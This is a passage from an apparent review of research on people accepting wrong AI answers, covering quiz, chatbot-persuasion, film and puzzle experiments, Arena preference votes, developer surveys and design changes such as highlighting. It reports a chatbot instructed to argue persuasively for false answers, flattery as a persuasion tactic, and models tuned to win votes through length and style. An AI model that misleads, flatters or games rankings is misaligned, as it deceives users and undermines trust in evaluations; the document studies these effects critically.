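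The tables in Gor and colleagues' paper contradict its statement that over-reliance rises above 10% when both agents agree on a wrong answer. Teams that were right at first never gave up their answer when the agents agreed with each other. Another table covers cases in which a team changed its answer and either the team or an agent had offered the right one. In 375 of these cases, the team adopted an answer that both agents shared, and that answer was always right. The figure above 10% probably refers to the 62 cases in which neither agent backed the team, whether or not the agents agreed with each other. The tournaments therefore don't show that two AIs with the same wrong answer can persuade experts to give up a right one.

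Agreement did influence the teams in other ways. They switched 82% of the time when both agents gave the same right answer, but only 45% when the agents disagreed, even if one of them was right. Teams did especially badly when one agent repeated their mistake and the other had the right answer, keeping their wrong answer in 20 of 31 cases (64.5%). Overall, teams failed to adopt an available right answer 3.9% of the time.

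### Which explanations the teams chose

Gor and colleagues also measured 57 features of the agents' explanations. They tested how well each feature alone predicted which of two explanations a team would choose and whether the answer was right. The presence of quotation marks predicted the team's choice 70% of the time. Similarity in meaning between the explanation and the question predicted it 66% of the time, but both features predicted correctness only weakly.

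Whether the explanation showed an understanding of the question best predicted correctness (76%), followed closely by whether it cited specific clues from the question (74%), showed knowledge of the subject (74%) and reasoned coherently (72%). Of these four, only citing clues was also among the ten best predictors of what teams chose.

These results are correlations. Nobody added or removed quotation marks to test their effect, so teams may have been responding to the quoted evidence. GPT-4o rated the explanations for understanding and coherence, and it may have given higher ratings to those whose answers it identified as right. The analysis also covers all choices between two explanations, not just those in which a team gave up a right answer.

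### Students and a persuasive chatbot

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher rates. In the first of its four experiments, 123 psychology students answered 30 two-option questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts, and rated their confidence from 0% to 100%. They then discussed five of the questions with OpenAI's GPT-4.5 chatbot and answered them again. The researchers had told the chatbot which answer to argue for and allowed it to give false information. The students knew only that the chatbot might be wrong. They learned the right answer after each conversation.

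In the last conversation, the chatbot always argued against the student's first answer. Students whose first answer was right gave it up 82% of the time, rising to 96% among the 24 whose chatbot had been right in all four earlier conversations. These are harmful switch rates in the strict sense, since the student was right and the chatbot wrong. But students whose first answer was wrong gave it up about as often (76%), so students were no better at resisting false arguments than true ones.

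For the last conversation, Jones and colleagues chose questions on which the student had been least confident. Average confidence was only 21%, so many of the right answers must have been lucky guesses. Suppose 20 of 100 people know the answer to a two-option question and the other 80 guess, half of them correctly, so that 60 people are right. If the AI then argues for the wrong answer and only the guessers follow it, 40 of those 60 switch. The harmful switch rate is 67%, although no one gave up anything they knew. Lucky guesses are less of a problem in quizzes where players have to come up with an answer such as "nitrogen" themselves, because they are seldom right by luck.

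Guessing is less likely to explain the earlier conversations, which covered questions students had answered very confidently (91% on average). In the first conversation, before the chatbot had a track record, students gave up right answers 61% of the time. Their confidence may not have meant much, though, because they got only 49% of the 30 questions right. When the chatbot was always wrong, the rate fell from 56% in the first conversation to 35% in the fourth, as students learned from the feedback. Without feedback, a chatbot that was always wrong still persuaded people 48% of the time.

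In *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models* (2026), people could revise a decision after reading a model's analysis. They changed from right to wrong in 2.4% of cases with GPT-5.1, 1.2% with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 6.6% with a small open model. These appear to be percentages of all cases, including those in which people were wrong to begin with, because the paper subtracts these harmful changes from the helpful ones (25.6% for GPT-5.1). If so, they aren't comparable with the much higher 82%.

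### Wrong advice about films

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, report five experiments with 3,132 people. They asked six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and chose details that their AI model, Step 3.5 Flash, nearly always got wrong. Participants could always decline to answer.

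In Study 2, which had 812 participants, some people could request the AI's answer to each question and others could not. These are the results when no money was at stake (the row for wrong answers is the remainder):

| | Without AI | With AI available |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 28% | 10% |
| "I don't know" | 17% | 1% |
| Wrong | 55% | 89% |
| Average confidence, from 0 to 100 | 29.6 | 75.9 |

Wrong answers rose by 34 percentage points, while correct answers fell by a net 18 points and "don't know" answers by a net 16. By the formula for group comparisons, people lost at least 64% of the correct answers they would have given alone. Marcoccia and colleagues conclude that people abandoned answers "they knew, or could have reached". The researchers did not record first answers, so they can't distinguish the answers people knew from those they could have reached. Participants requested advice on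 an average of 5.4 of the six questions, and many may have done so before trying to remember the film.

Marcoccia and colleagues also argue that people can't have been sensibly delegating to a reliable tool, because the tool was wrong. But participants couldn't have known that the researchers had selected questions the AI would get wrong, and anyone who had found chatbots accurate about films had a good reason to believe one about a uniform.

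Accuracy improved somewhat when money was at stake. Other participants in Study 2 earned 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one. They requested advice slightly less often, and 17% of their answers were right, compared with 10% without these incentives. In Study 4, the advice appeared automatically, so people could not avoid seeing it. Incentives still raised the share of right answers from 7% to 14%, which suggests that people also rejected more of the advice they saw. Without AI, 27% of answers were right.

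### Cognitive surrender

Shaw and Nave (2026, *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*) call it "cognitive surrender" when people adopt an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny, in place of their own intuition or reasoning. Their three experiments, with 1,372 people, used puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people say 10.

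In the first experiment, people without AI solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Others could consult a chatbot that randomly gave either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation. They solved 71.0% when the chatbot was right and 31.5% when it was wrong. People with access to the chatbot were more confident in their answers overall (77.0% versus 65.3%).

When participants consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they followed it 79.8% of the time. Shaw and Nave did not record first answers, so this is not a harmful switch rate. The chatbot's wrong answer was also the one that people often reach by themselves, so many of those who followed it might have given it anyway. The comparison between groups implies that at least 31% of correct answers were lost. That minimum covers all the puzzles, including the roughly half on which people never opened the chat.

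In the third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer and found out immediately whether they had been right. They rejected 42.3% of the wrong advice they had asked for, compared with 20.0% in the control group. They also followed more of the right advice (92.2% against 87.6%), so they were better at telling right advice from wrong. The feedback may explain much of this, because it showed them that the chatbot made mistakes.

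### Explanations aimed at the reader's own answer

An AI with access to the reader's view can argue against that view directly. For example, it could tell the developer, "Your loop is a sensible habit with other libraries, but here it only repeats what `get` already does."

Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2025) tested explanations of this kind in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*. They asked 628 people to choose the best of seven forms of exercise for fictional characters. One character, Natalie, was 62 and wanted to build muscle and become more flexible. Someone who chose resistance training for her might read that it could build more muscle but that pilates would do more for her flexibility. The AI was wrong about 4 of the 14 characters.

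In an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, one group chose an exercise and then saw the AI's suggestion, with an explanation of why it was better than their own choice. When the AI was wrong, their final answers matched its suggestion 59% of the time. Another group saw the suggestion with an ordinary explanation before choosing, and matched it 58% of the time. Earlier experiments had found that people who decide first rely less on wrong advice, so the researchers suggest that explanations aimed at people's own choices were persuasive enough to weaken that effect.

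That is plausible, but the experiment had no group that chose first and then saw an ordinary explanation. Choosing first may simply have given little protection in this task. The 59% also isn't a harmful switch rate, because some participants had already picked the AI's wrong answer. The researchers had chosen the AI's mistakes from the wrong answers people were most likely to give. When the AI was wrong, people across all the groups with AI were right 14% of the time, compared with 29% for people who judged the same characters without AI. This implies that at least half of the correct answers were lost.

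Participants who chose first and then read why the AI's choice was better felt less competent than those who saw a similar explanation before choosing. But they did not feel detectably less competent than people who had no AI. Reading why the AI's choice was better may have removed a confidence boost instead of making them doubt themselves.

### Why the rates differ

The experiments that recorded first answers give the most comparable rates. This table includes the logic puzzles that Fregosi and colleagues used to test confidence labels:

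| Study | Correct first answers counted | Share given up |
|---|---|---|
| Fregosi and colleagues | Wrong advice labelled low confidence | about 12% |
| Gor and colleagues | Neither AI agent backed the team | 12.9% |
| Fregosi and colleagues | Wrong advice labelled high confidence | about 32% |
| Jones and colleagues | Confident students, fourth conversation with an always-wrong chatbot | 35% |
| Jones and colleagues | Confident students, first conversation | 61% |
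| Jones and colleagues | Unsure students, last conversation | 82% |

Expertise probably explains part of the difference. The quiz players had practised for years and could usually tell when they knew an answer. Teams gave up a right answer 1.3% of the time when they were confident in it and 8.8% of the time when they were unsure, although the second figure is only 3 of 34 cases. Among Jones's students, each extra 10 points of initial confidence went with about 11% lower odds of being persuaded.

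The type of question also matters, partly because people can guess correctly when there are two options, and partly because some questions make it easier to check the AI's answer. A quiz player can check whether a suggested name fits every clue, but someone who can't picture a film has nothing to check the answer against.

Deciding on an answer before seeing the AI's advice can't by itself explain the low rate in the tournaments, because Jones's students also decided first and had the highest rates. In the film and puzzle experiments, people could consult the AI before thinking, which probably added to the losses. Stakes are a weaker explanation. Small payments reduced reliance on wrong advice about films, but most of the loss remained, and no one compared quiz teams with and without prizes. The quiz players could also discuss the advice with teammates, and their AI agents were not instructed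 to argue for a false answer.

A developer who has read the source code of Requests is much like the quiz players. One who wrote the retry loop as a precaution, without knowing what `get` does, is closer to the unsure students. Researchers would count both developers' initial answers as correct, but only the developer who had read the code would be giving up knowledge by switching to a wrong answer.

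### What causes people to give way

Random assignment shows that a few features, including an accurate record, made people give way more often. In Jones's last conversation, the chatbot persuaded 95% of students when it had been right four times and 61% when it had been wrong four times, counting both right and wrong arguments. In another experiment, a conversation persuaded people more often than a bare statement such as "The correct answer is: A". A conversation adds arguments as well as length and a friendly tone, so this comparison doesn't test presentation alone. Stated confidence probably has an effect too, but Fregosi and colleagues always showed each puzzle with the same confidence label, so differences between the puzzles may explain some of the apparent effect.

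Other features, such as quotation marks and familiar wording in the quiz, have only been correlated with persuasion. Flattery was the tactic most strongly associated with success in Jones's experiments, but the researchers did not assign it at random. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), which also recorded participants' first choices, written explanations seemed most convincing to those with no experience of AI, whether or not the AI was right.

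People who give up a correct answer can end up more confident, so "self-doubt" may be the wrong name for what happens. In Jones's last conversation, students' average confidence rose from 21% to 76%, and most of them had changed their answer. In the film and puzzle experiments, people with access to AI also finished more confident than people without it, even though many of their answers were wrong. A product that asked users whether they felt uncertain could therefore miss many harmful switches.

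Little of this evidence concerns technical content. Half of Jones and colleagues' questions were about physics, and some of the quiz questions were about science, but none of these experiments included questions about software. Jones and colleagues also told students not to use outside sources, whereas a developer can open a manual or run a test. The programmers in Li and colleagues' experiment wrote their own JavaScript before they saw GPT-4's solution, which is the right order for measuring harmful switches, but every solution they saw was correct. Repeating that experiment with some wrong solutions would show how often programmers replace working code with code that fails.

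## Preference votes, surveys and reports from everyday use

In the experiments described so far, researchers chose most of the questions and usually knew which answers were wrong. Evidence from everyday use covers questions people wanted answered and code they needed, but it rarely records which answers were right, so it can't directly show how often people accept wrong ones.

### Separating style from the model

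The largest body of such evidence comes from Chatbot Arena, a public website that began as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. It later became LMArena and is now called Arena. A visitor types a question, two unnamed models answer side by side, and the visitor votes for the better answer. The site ranks the models by these votes.

A model could win votes because its answers are more accurate or because they are longer and tidier. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes how the site's team tried to separate the two. The usual method, the Bradley-Terry model, gives each AI model a strength score and predicts each vote from the difference between two scores. The team added a term for style:

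**chance that A wins = 1 / (1 + e^−d)**

**d = (strength of A − strength of B) + sum of (style coefficient × style difference)**

The four style features are an answer's length and its counts of headings, list items and bold phrases. For each feature, the difference between answers A and B is A's count minus B's, divided by their sum and then rescaled. A 20-token difference therefore matters much more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens than between answers of 500 and 520. The regression can separate style from strength because a model's answers vary in style. If a model wins more often when its answer is longer than its rival's, the regression attributes this to length rather than to the model.

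The last column of this table, calculated from the published coefficients, gives the chance that an answer beats one from an equally strong model when it is one unit higher on that feature and the same on the others. A unit is presumably one standard deviation, which is a typical difference between two answers.

| Feature | Coefficient with length alone or formatting alone | Coefficient with all four features | Chance of winning |
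|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.267 | 0.249 | 56.2% |
| List items | 0.111 | 0.031 | 50.8% |
| Headings | 0.044 | 0.024 | 50.6% |
| Bold phrases | 0.056 | 0.019 | 50.5% |

Length affects these votes far more than formatting does. The coefficient for lists falls by about 70% when the regression includes length, because long answers tend to contain more lists. Without an experiment on formatting alone, these votes are some of the best available evidence on headings, lists and bold type. They suggest that such formatting has little influence once length is accounted for, which agrees with Xue and colleagues' results.

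Small coefficients can still change a close ranking. When LMSYS controlled for all four features, Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 6th to 4th, while GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th to 11th and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th. Five models had shared sixth place, so some of these moves may reflect small changes in score. LMSYS describes Llama 3.1 405B as rising substantially, but in the published table it stayed sixth overall and moved only from fourth to third on hard questions.

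LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* later repeated the analysis with emoji and emotional tone added. Length again had by far the largest coefficient (0.238). A very positive tone gained about as many votes as extra headings (0.029 each), a negative tone lost votes (−0.043), and emoji made almost no difference.

These are correlations, and longer answers may be better. LMSYS notes that step-by-step reasoning, for example, can make an answer both longer and more accurate. Controlling for length would then remove some of the effect of quality along with that of style. The team hoped to run randomised trials, which would settle whether length itself affects people's preferences.

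Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) describes two voting biases that the site corrected in May 2026. They appeared when the site turned some ordinary chats into comparisons. Voters favoured the answer on the left, and they favoured models from the company whose model had written the earlier replies. If the site places answers at random, position is unrelated to quality, so the first bias is purely an effect of presentation. The changelog doesn't give the size of that bias.

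### Votes for citations

*Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) applied the same kind of regression to 12,652 votes about answers from models with web search. Longer answers won more votes (0.334), as did answers with more citations (0.209). The effect of length was less than half as large when people were looking up a fact (0.156).

For about 800 conversations, the team then used a program to retrieve the cited pages and an LLM to judge whether each page supported the claim, contradicted it or was irrelevant. Supporting citations had a coefficient of 0.29 and irrelevant ones 0.27, so an irrelevant citation was associated with almost as large an increase in votes as a supporting one. Contradicting citations had no significant effect. This fits the citation experiments, in which most people did not open the links.

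The analysis is weaker evidence that irrelevant citations mislead people. Some of the irrelevant pages were loosely related to the claim, so a voter who glanced at the link could reasonably have found it suitable. Answers that make more claims also have room for more citations of every kind, so voters may have been rewarding thoroughness. The analysis did not check whether the claims were true.

The coefficients from ordinary chat may not apply to search either. In August 2025, Arena stopped applying its style correction to the search ranking by default, because style affected search votes differently.

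### From votes to training

Votes can influence how later models write, because developers can use them in reinforcement learning from human feedback to train a reward model, which predicts people's ratings. Suppose the longer of two equally good answers wins 56% of the votes. A reward model trained on those votes will score longer answers higher, and the LLM will learn to write longer answers whether or not they are true.

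In October 2024 Arena said that most LLMs were optimised with a reward model or an LLM judge that approximates human preference. These substitutes have their own biases. *From Lists to Emojis* describes preference models that favour lists, links, bold text and emoji, and reports that adding less than 1% biased examples to the training data was enough to create a significant bias. Feuer et al. (2025), in *Style Outweighs Substance*, found that LLM judges put style ahead of factual accuracy and safety.

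A Manning textbook uses "chattiness" to describe the longer answers, heavy formatting, emoji and bulleted lists of models trained on human feedback. Its author doesn't consider this purely a fault, because style is part of how people take in information and users get some value from a more enjoyable model.

Public rankings give companies another reason to train for votes. In 2025 Meta entered an experimental version of its Llama 4 model in LMArena's ranking. LMArena later said Meta should have made clear that this version was customised "to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). That version dropped in the ranking when LMArena controlled for style and sentiment. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) describes companies testing models privately on the site and reporting scores selectively, and argues that unequal access to the site's data allowed some companies to overfit to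 its votes. LMArena has defended testing before release, arguing that it is good to help models suit millions of people's preferences.

All this shows that companies can train presentation into their models and have a reason to. It doesn't show how much of a current model's formatting comes from votes, because companies also use other training signals, such as whether code passes its tests. It also doesn't show that the training makes people accept more errors. Wen and colleagues' experiment with students tested that more directly, but it had serious problems. Rankings have also begun to use evidence besides votes. In June 2026, Arena added a ranking for AI agents that also draws on what users do, such as downloading a file or trying again.

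### Preferring an answer without believing it

Suppose both answers to the question about `requests.get` state that retries are built in, and the visitor votes for the one with the neater code block. The visitor may have believed both answers, or known that both were wrong and picked the one that was easier to read. Miroyan and colleagues therefore don't treat the winning answer as the correct one. To check that people weren't voting at random, they had three experts judge 100 of the comparisons. Excluding ties, the experts agreed with the original voter 68% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

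*Style Over Substance* (2025) comes closer to measuring belief. Its raters gave better marks to answers with factual errors than to answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes. They may have missed the errors, or noticed them and minded them less. The study also had raters judge each quality separately instead of giving one overall rating. This improved the ratings from LLMs, especially on factual accuracy, but did not significantly improve those from crowd workers. Separate ratings should have helped if the crowd workers had noticed the errors but cared more about style, so they probably missed at least some of them.

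### How developers check code

Surveys can cover behaviour that preference votes leave out, such as whether people check an answer before they use it. *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (Latif, Raihan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 116 regular users of AI coding assistants in Bangladesh, mostly software engineers. Of these, 25.0% said they read every line of generated code thoroughly before running it, 44.8% said they read the code but expected to miss subtle errors, and 30.2% said they skimmed it or ran it immediately.

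People who read more carefully were less likely to accept code because it "looks right" (a rank correlation of −0.68, where −1 means exactly opposite orders). They were also less likely to relax their checks when an answer sounded confident (−0.62), and they had less often accepted code that later turned out to have a bug (−0.53). People who were more likely to accept code because it looked right reported more such bugs (0.66).

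These correlations are large, but both measures in each one come from the same person's answers. Someone who thinks of themselves as careful may report reading every line, resisting attractive code and letting few bugs through, even if none of it is quite true. Careless readers may also notice fewer of the bugs they accept, which would make the true correlation with bugs stronger than the reported one. The phrase "looks right" also doesn't separate presentation from content, because a developer might mean that the code is tidy or that its logic seems sound.

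In the survey, 99.1% of respondents had at some point accepted AI code with a subtle bug. That figure means little without a comparison, since most developers have probably also accepted code with a subtle bug from a colleague.

The share of people who read every line of the code rose sharply at eight years of programming experience. It was between 9.7% and 12.9% in each group with up to seven years, 50.0% among those with 8 to 15 years, and 53.3% among those with more. The two most experienced groups had only 41 people between them, however. Reading more of the code may also not mean catching more of the errors, since experienced programmers in Kaufman's experiment were not detectably better at judging assertions.

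Other surveys report different amounts of checking, partly because their questions differ. In *From Prompting to Verification*, Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe (2026) surveyed 162 people who practise "vibe coding", generating software from written requests and judging it mainly by running it. About 45% of the professional developers reported always checking the code before use. Only people without programming training reported never checking it. Yet the people who checked least had a similar opinion of the code's quality to the other groups. They may have lacked the skills to check it.

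Running the code was also the usual check among academic researchers who program. O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty (2026), in *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants*, analysed 506 descriptions of a recent task, collected in 2025:

| How researchers checked the AI's output | Share of descriptions |
|---|---|
| Ran the code | 52.8% |
| Inspected its output | 22.5% |
| Read the code | 19.4% |
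| Consulted documentation or another reference | 8.9% |
| Used a test suite | 2.8% |
| Asked a colleague to review it | 2.0% |

O'Brien and colleagues found no reliable link between how people checked the output and how confident they were in their evaluation. Confidence depended more on how much they trusted the tool and their own ability to do the task. Less experienced programmers trusted the tool more than themselves, and the reverse was true of experienced ones. The participating researchers described tasks from memory and may have left out routine steps, so the true share who read the code is probably above 19.4%.

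These three surveys reveal little about which features of an answer make people trust it. *What Needs Attention?* (Choudhuri, Trinkenreich and colleagues, 2025) did include presentation in a survey of 238 developers at GitHub and Microsoft. Developers who rated the tools' output more highly also trusted the tools more. But the rating combined presentation with performance, security and how well the output suited the developer's way of working, so any of these could account for the result.

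### What reviewers trust in pull requests

A pull request is a proposed change to a project's code, which another developer normally reviews before it is accepted. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 software practitioners from 31 countries, using matching questions about pull requests from people and from AI. More than three quarters of the practitioners had reviewed at least ten AI-written pull requests.

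| Reviewers' answers | Human-written | AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| High or very high trust before reviewing | 52.7% | 15.5% |
| Trust depends on the size of the change | 45.0% | 57.7% |
| Trust depends on how well the author (or the person prompting the AI) knows that part of the code | 72.5% | 44.1% |
| Approve mainly because tests cover the risky behaviour | 41.0% | 23.8% |
| Approve mainly because they have reasoned through the critical cases | 28.5% | 55.2% |
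| Block the change if part of it remains uncertain | 19.4% | 43.9% |

For human-written changes, 77.9% of reviewers based their trust partly on the author's track record. For AI-written changes, 57.5% considered the expertise of the person who prompted the AI, and 32.3% considered the AI tool's reputation. Reviewers therefore seem to care more about whether a person understands the change than about which tool wrote it.

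They also reported giving the written description lower priority when a change was AI-written. When they ranked eight review activities by time spent, understanding the description fell from an average rank of 3.0 for human-written changes to 4.0 for AI-written ones, while running the code rose from 6.0 to 4.9. Some had learned to give less weight to polish. Of the 158 people who explained why AI-written changes were harder to approve, 29.1% mentioned code that looked convincing but was wrong, and 15.8% mentioned weak or misleading tests and explanations.

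The survey measured what reviewers think they do, and experiments on behaviour give less reason to believe that people follow these sensible habits. Rahman and colleagues describe an experiment by Singh and colleagues in which 385 developers decided whether to accept a code revision. Labelling the revision as AI-written or human-written had no detectable effect on their decisions, although the survey suggests that reviewers would have been stricter with AI. More complex code led developers to accept more of the incorrect revisions. Similarly, in Wen's study, students approved more wrong programs after training had made the programs harder to read.

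Both findings can be true, because a reviewer may distrust AI-written changes in general and still find no fault in a particular one. The survey also covers only changes that somebody reviews. According to repository studies that Rahman and colleagues cite, many pull requests from AI agents receive no human review.

### General trust among developers

Stack Overflow's annual survey reaches far more people. ADTmag's *Stack Overflow Survey* (2026) gives the number of responses in 2025 as 49,009, from 166 countries. The survey's main finding about AI, according to Stack Overflow's *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025), was that use had risen while trust had fallen. The Decoder's *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever, but trust is slipping* and The Letter Two's *Developer Confidence in AI Is Dropping, Even as Use Rises* (2025) give these figures:

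| Stack Overflow survey | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Use AI tools or plan to | 76% | 84% |
| Trust the accuracy of AI output | 43% | 33% |
| Distrust it | 31% | 46% |

Over-reliance may not have fallen by a similar amount. People can use a tool they distrust, as Acar's participant did with a snippet they knew was a bad idea. The question also covers AI output as a whole, so a developer who distrusts it in general may still believe "No, retries are built in" because nothing in that answer seems suspicious.

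The decline may have occurred because developers found more errors through experience and became better at judging how far to trust AI, because they began to give it harder tasks, or because the wider group of users in 2025 included more sceptics. The survey can't separate these explanations, and it had no questions about layout, length or tone.

Our World in Data also warns that the respondents are not a random sample, because frequent Stack Overflow users are more likely to see the survey. The question about AI use changed in the 2026 edition to cover tools and agents "in your role at work", so that year's usage figures are not directly comparable with earlier ones.

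### False security reports and unexplained papers

Case reports describe people dealing with polished AI content that turned out to be wrong or that its author did not understand. One of the best-known cases involves curl, a widely used program for transferring data over the internet. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, complained in a January 2024 blog post that people were using LLMs to write reports of security flaws, hoping to earn the rewards the project then paid.

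One report claimed that curl's code for WebSocket connections had a buffer overflow, a fault in which a program writes past the end of the memory reserved for it. The report looked plausible enough that Stenberg asked the sender several questions before concluding that the flaw didn't exist. He said that a well-written false report can take much longer to dismiss than a badly written one, which takes moments. The curl project stopped paying for reports at the end of January 2026.

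The curl developers lost time checking these reports but rejected them, so the case doesn't show experts accepting false content. Some senders may have believed the LLM, while others may have sent anything that had a chance of earning money. The curl developers also look hard for mistakes and write publicly about what they find. Another project that accepted a false report and "fixed" a nonexistent flaw might never have discovered the mistake.

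In 2025 curl also fixed dozens of real faults that a researcher had found with AI tools. Rejecting every report that looked AI-written would have meant missing them. Repository research cited by Rahman and colleagues links AI-generated contributions with a heavier review burden in open-source projects. Many projects have responded by allowing AI help but requiring contributors to disclose it and take responsibility for the result.

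*STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) sets out experimental rules for a leading conference in theoretical computer science. The programme committee introduced them because AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Each submission needs a video in which an author explains the work, and authors may submit at most five papers. Both authors and reviewers may use AI.

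The video is meant to show that the author understands the argument. A clear and complete paper is now weaker evidence of that, because an LLM can write one for someone who doesn't understand it.

But an author may be unable to explain a correct AI-written proof, or may fluently explain one with a mistake in it. A good explanation could make the mistake harder for reviewers to notice, as written explanations did in several experiments. The rules are evidence that the committee is worried, but they don't measure how many wrong papers reviewers have accepted. To find out whether the videos help, the committee could have some reviewers judge papers with known errors after watching the video and others judge the same papers without it.

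## Tests of design changes

A design change is worth making if it leads people to accept fewer wrong answers without rejecting many more right ones or taking much longer. Few experiments measure all three. Some measure only how many decisions were correct, and others collect only ratings.

### Highlighting doubtful code

An LLM writes one token at a time and calculates a probability for each, so a simple way to warn readers is to highlight the low-probability tokens. *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (Vasconcelos et al., 2023) compared this with highlighting the tokens that programmers were most likely to change.

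Thirty employees of a large American technology company each did three Python tasks, starting from faulty code written by Codex. They had ten minutes per task and could run tests at any time. Each person did one task without highlights and one with each of the two kinds of highlight. To find which code was likely to need changing, the researchers had six other programmers fix the same code and highlighted whatever at least four of them had altered.

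| Highlighting | Tests passed | Average time (minutes) | Highlighted tokens kept | Other tokens kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.3% | 9.28 | – | 79.3% |
| Improbable tokens | 30.0% | 9.58 | 73.9% | 80.9% |
| Tokens likely to be edited | 50.0% | 8.61 | 35.3% | 87.1% |

People worked significantly faster when highlights marked tokens likely to be edited than when they marked improbable tokens. The differences in tests passed could be due to chance (p = 0.145). Improbable tokens were often correct words such as `class`, `else` and `return`, which start a new part of a program. The model may have given these words low probabilities because the program could have continued in several valid ways.

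The last column shows that when highlights marked likely edits, people left more of the remaining code alone than they did without highlights. That is useful if the highlights cover every error, but risky if they miss one. In one task, the highlights covered only a stray "0". Deleting it made the program pass every test the participants could run, but the program still failed on an edge case those tests didn't cover.

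The comparison also makes the edit highlights look better than they would in a product, because they came from people who had already fixed those programs. A product would have to predict edits to code that nobody has fixed yet. In the retry answer, it would probably highlight `max_retries`, since the line won't run with it. It would probably miss the sentence "retries are built in", because a programmer can get the code working without changing that sentence.

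### Highlighting, removing or blurring doubtful statements

In *Hide or Highlight*, Do and Geyer (2025) tested five ways of presenting biographies ChatGPT wrote about little-known people. On average, 43% of the facts in a biography were wrong. The 148 participants, all employees of one company, read four biographies each and judged one statement about each person. They could check each person's Wikipedia page.

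| Presentation | Statements judged correctly | Opened the Wikipedia link |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 78% | 58% |
| False parts highlighted in orange | 66% | 37% |
| True parts highlighted in blue | 78% | 60% |
| False parts replaced by "[..]" | 86% | 59% |
| False parts made vague | 90% | 56% |

When a false part was made vague, a move "to Paris in 1950", for example, became a move to another country in the 1950s. People judged statements significantly better when the false parts were missing or vague than when they were highlighted, but none of the four designs differed significantly from the unchanged text. If the low figure for orange highlights is real, some readers may have treated the highlights as a substitute for checking, since people shown orange highlights opened the link least often, though that difference could also be chance.

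Hiding errors changes the content as well as its presentation, so these results don't show that readers became better at spotting errors. A reader who couldn't find a statement in the biography may have guessed that it was false. People had also checked every statement beforehand, so the researchers knew which ones were false. A product would have to estimate which statements are false, and would sometimes delete true ones and keep false ones.

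A label can also describe the answer as a whole. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed each of 5,151 American adults one chatbot answer about a houseplant, a physics problem or a blood-pressure drug. Some answers were wrong, including one that multiplied force by mass to get an acceleration. Most participants also saw a factuality indicator, such as "high confidence", "30%" or a row of source icons.

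When answers came with a confidence indicator, the researchers varied its level independently of whether the answer was right. On a five-point scale of perceived accuracy, answers labeled high confidence averaged 3.77 and those labeled low confidence averaged 3.62. Right answers also averaged 3.77 and wrong ones 3.62. The uninformative label therefore affected ratings about as much as correctness did, and its effect was similar for right and wrong answers. Both effects were small, and the experiment measured only opinions.

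Warren and colleagues also interviewed eight chatbot users, who disagreed about what "confidence" meant. Some took a percentage to be the chance that the answer was right. Others took it to be the share of the answer that was accurate or came from its source. One thought high confidence meant that the system had already checked the answer, so users didn't need to. A developer who read the label that way would be less likely to look up `requests.get`.

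Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *U-Lens* that pointing out doubtful text isn't enough, because readers still have to work out what might be wrong and what to do about it. In their preliminary study, 12 people marked the parts of long LLM answers that they doubted. They marked single dates and terms, but also conflicts between sentences. One reader asked how something observed in 1054 could have been first detected in 1968. Highlighting improbable words might not expose such a conflict.

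U-Lens is a tool that groups doubtful passages into items to inspect, ranks them, and gives reasons for doubt and possible responses. Eighteen people checked answers with U-Lens and with a version that had ordinary confidence cues, without enough time to check everything. With U-Lens, they checked more efficiently, directed their effort better and reported a lower workload. The ranking seems the most promising part for long technical answers, although the sample was small and the tasks did not involve finding faults in code.

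### Disclaimers and implicit answers

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* tested changes that are much easier to make. About 400 people answered two logic questions from a law-school admissions test and estimated two quantities, such as the number of chickpeas in a picture. After each first answer, they saw advice from GPT-4o, which was right half the time, and could change their answers. One group saw the advice and an explanation. Another saw the same text with a reminder to verify it. A third saw improbable words highlighted in pink or red, and a fourth saw an argument for the answer that did not state it.

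On the logic questions, the disclaimer was the only change that significantly improved the balance between following right and wrong advice. People who saw it followed more of the right advice and less of the wrong advice. Highlighting and implicit answers significantly reduced how often people followed wrong advice. People also followed less of the right advice with these changes, though that drop could be due to chance. None of the changes significantly improved accuracy.

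The disclaimer result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it. On the estimation task, no change reliably improved the balance. Testing three changes on two tasks gives about a one in four chance of at least one false positive, even if none of the changes works. Each participant saw the warning only a few times, and the researchers expect people to stop noticing it if it appears under every answer.

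Leaving the answer implicit means people have to follow the argument to get the advice. In the estimation task, the researchers removed the last step of the calculation so that people had to do it themselves, though some may not have bothered. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) describes both highlighting and implicit answers as often taking extra time. For a question about `requests.get`, an implicit answer would be irritating and might not help, because a developer who reasoned from the false premise about three automatic attempts would still reach the false conclusion.

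### Declining to answer

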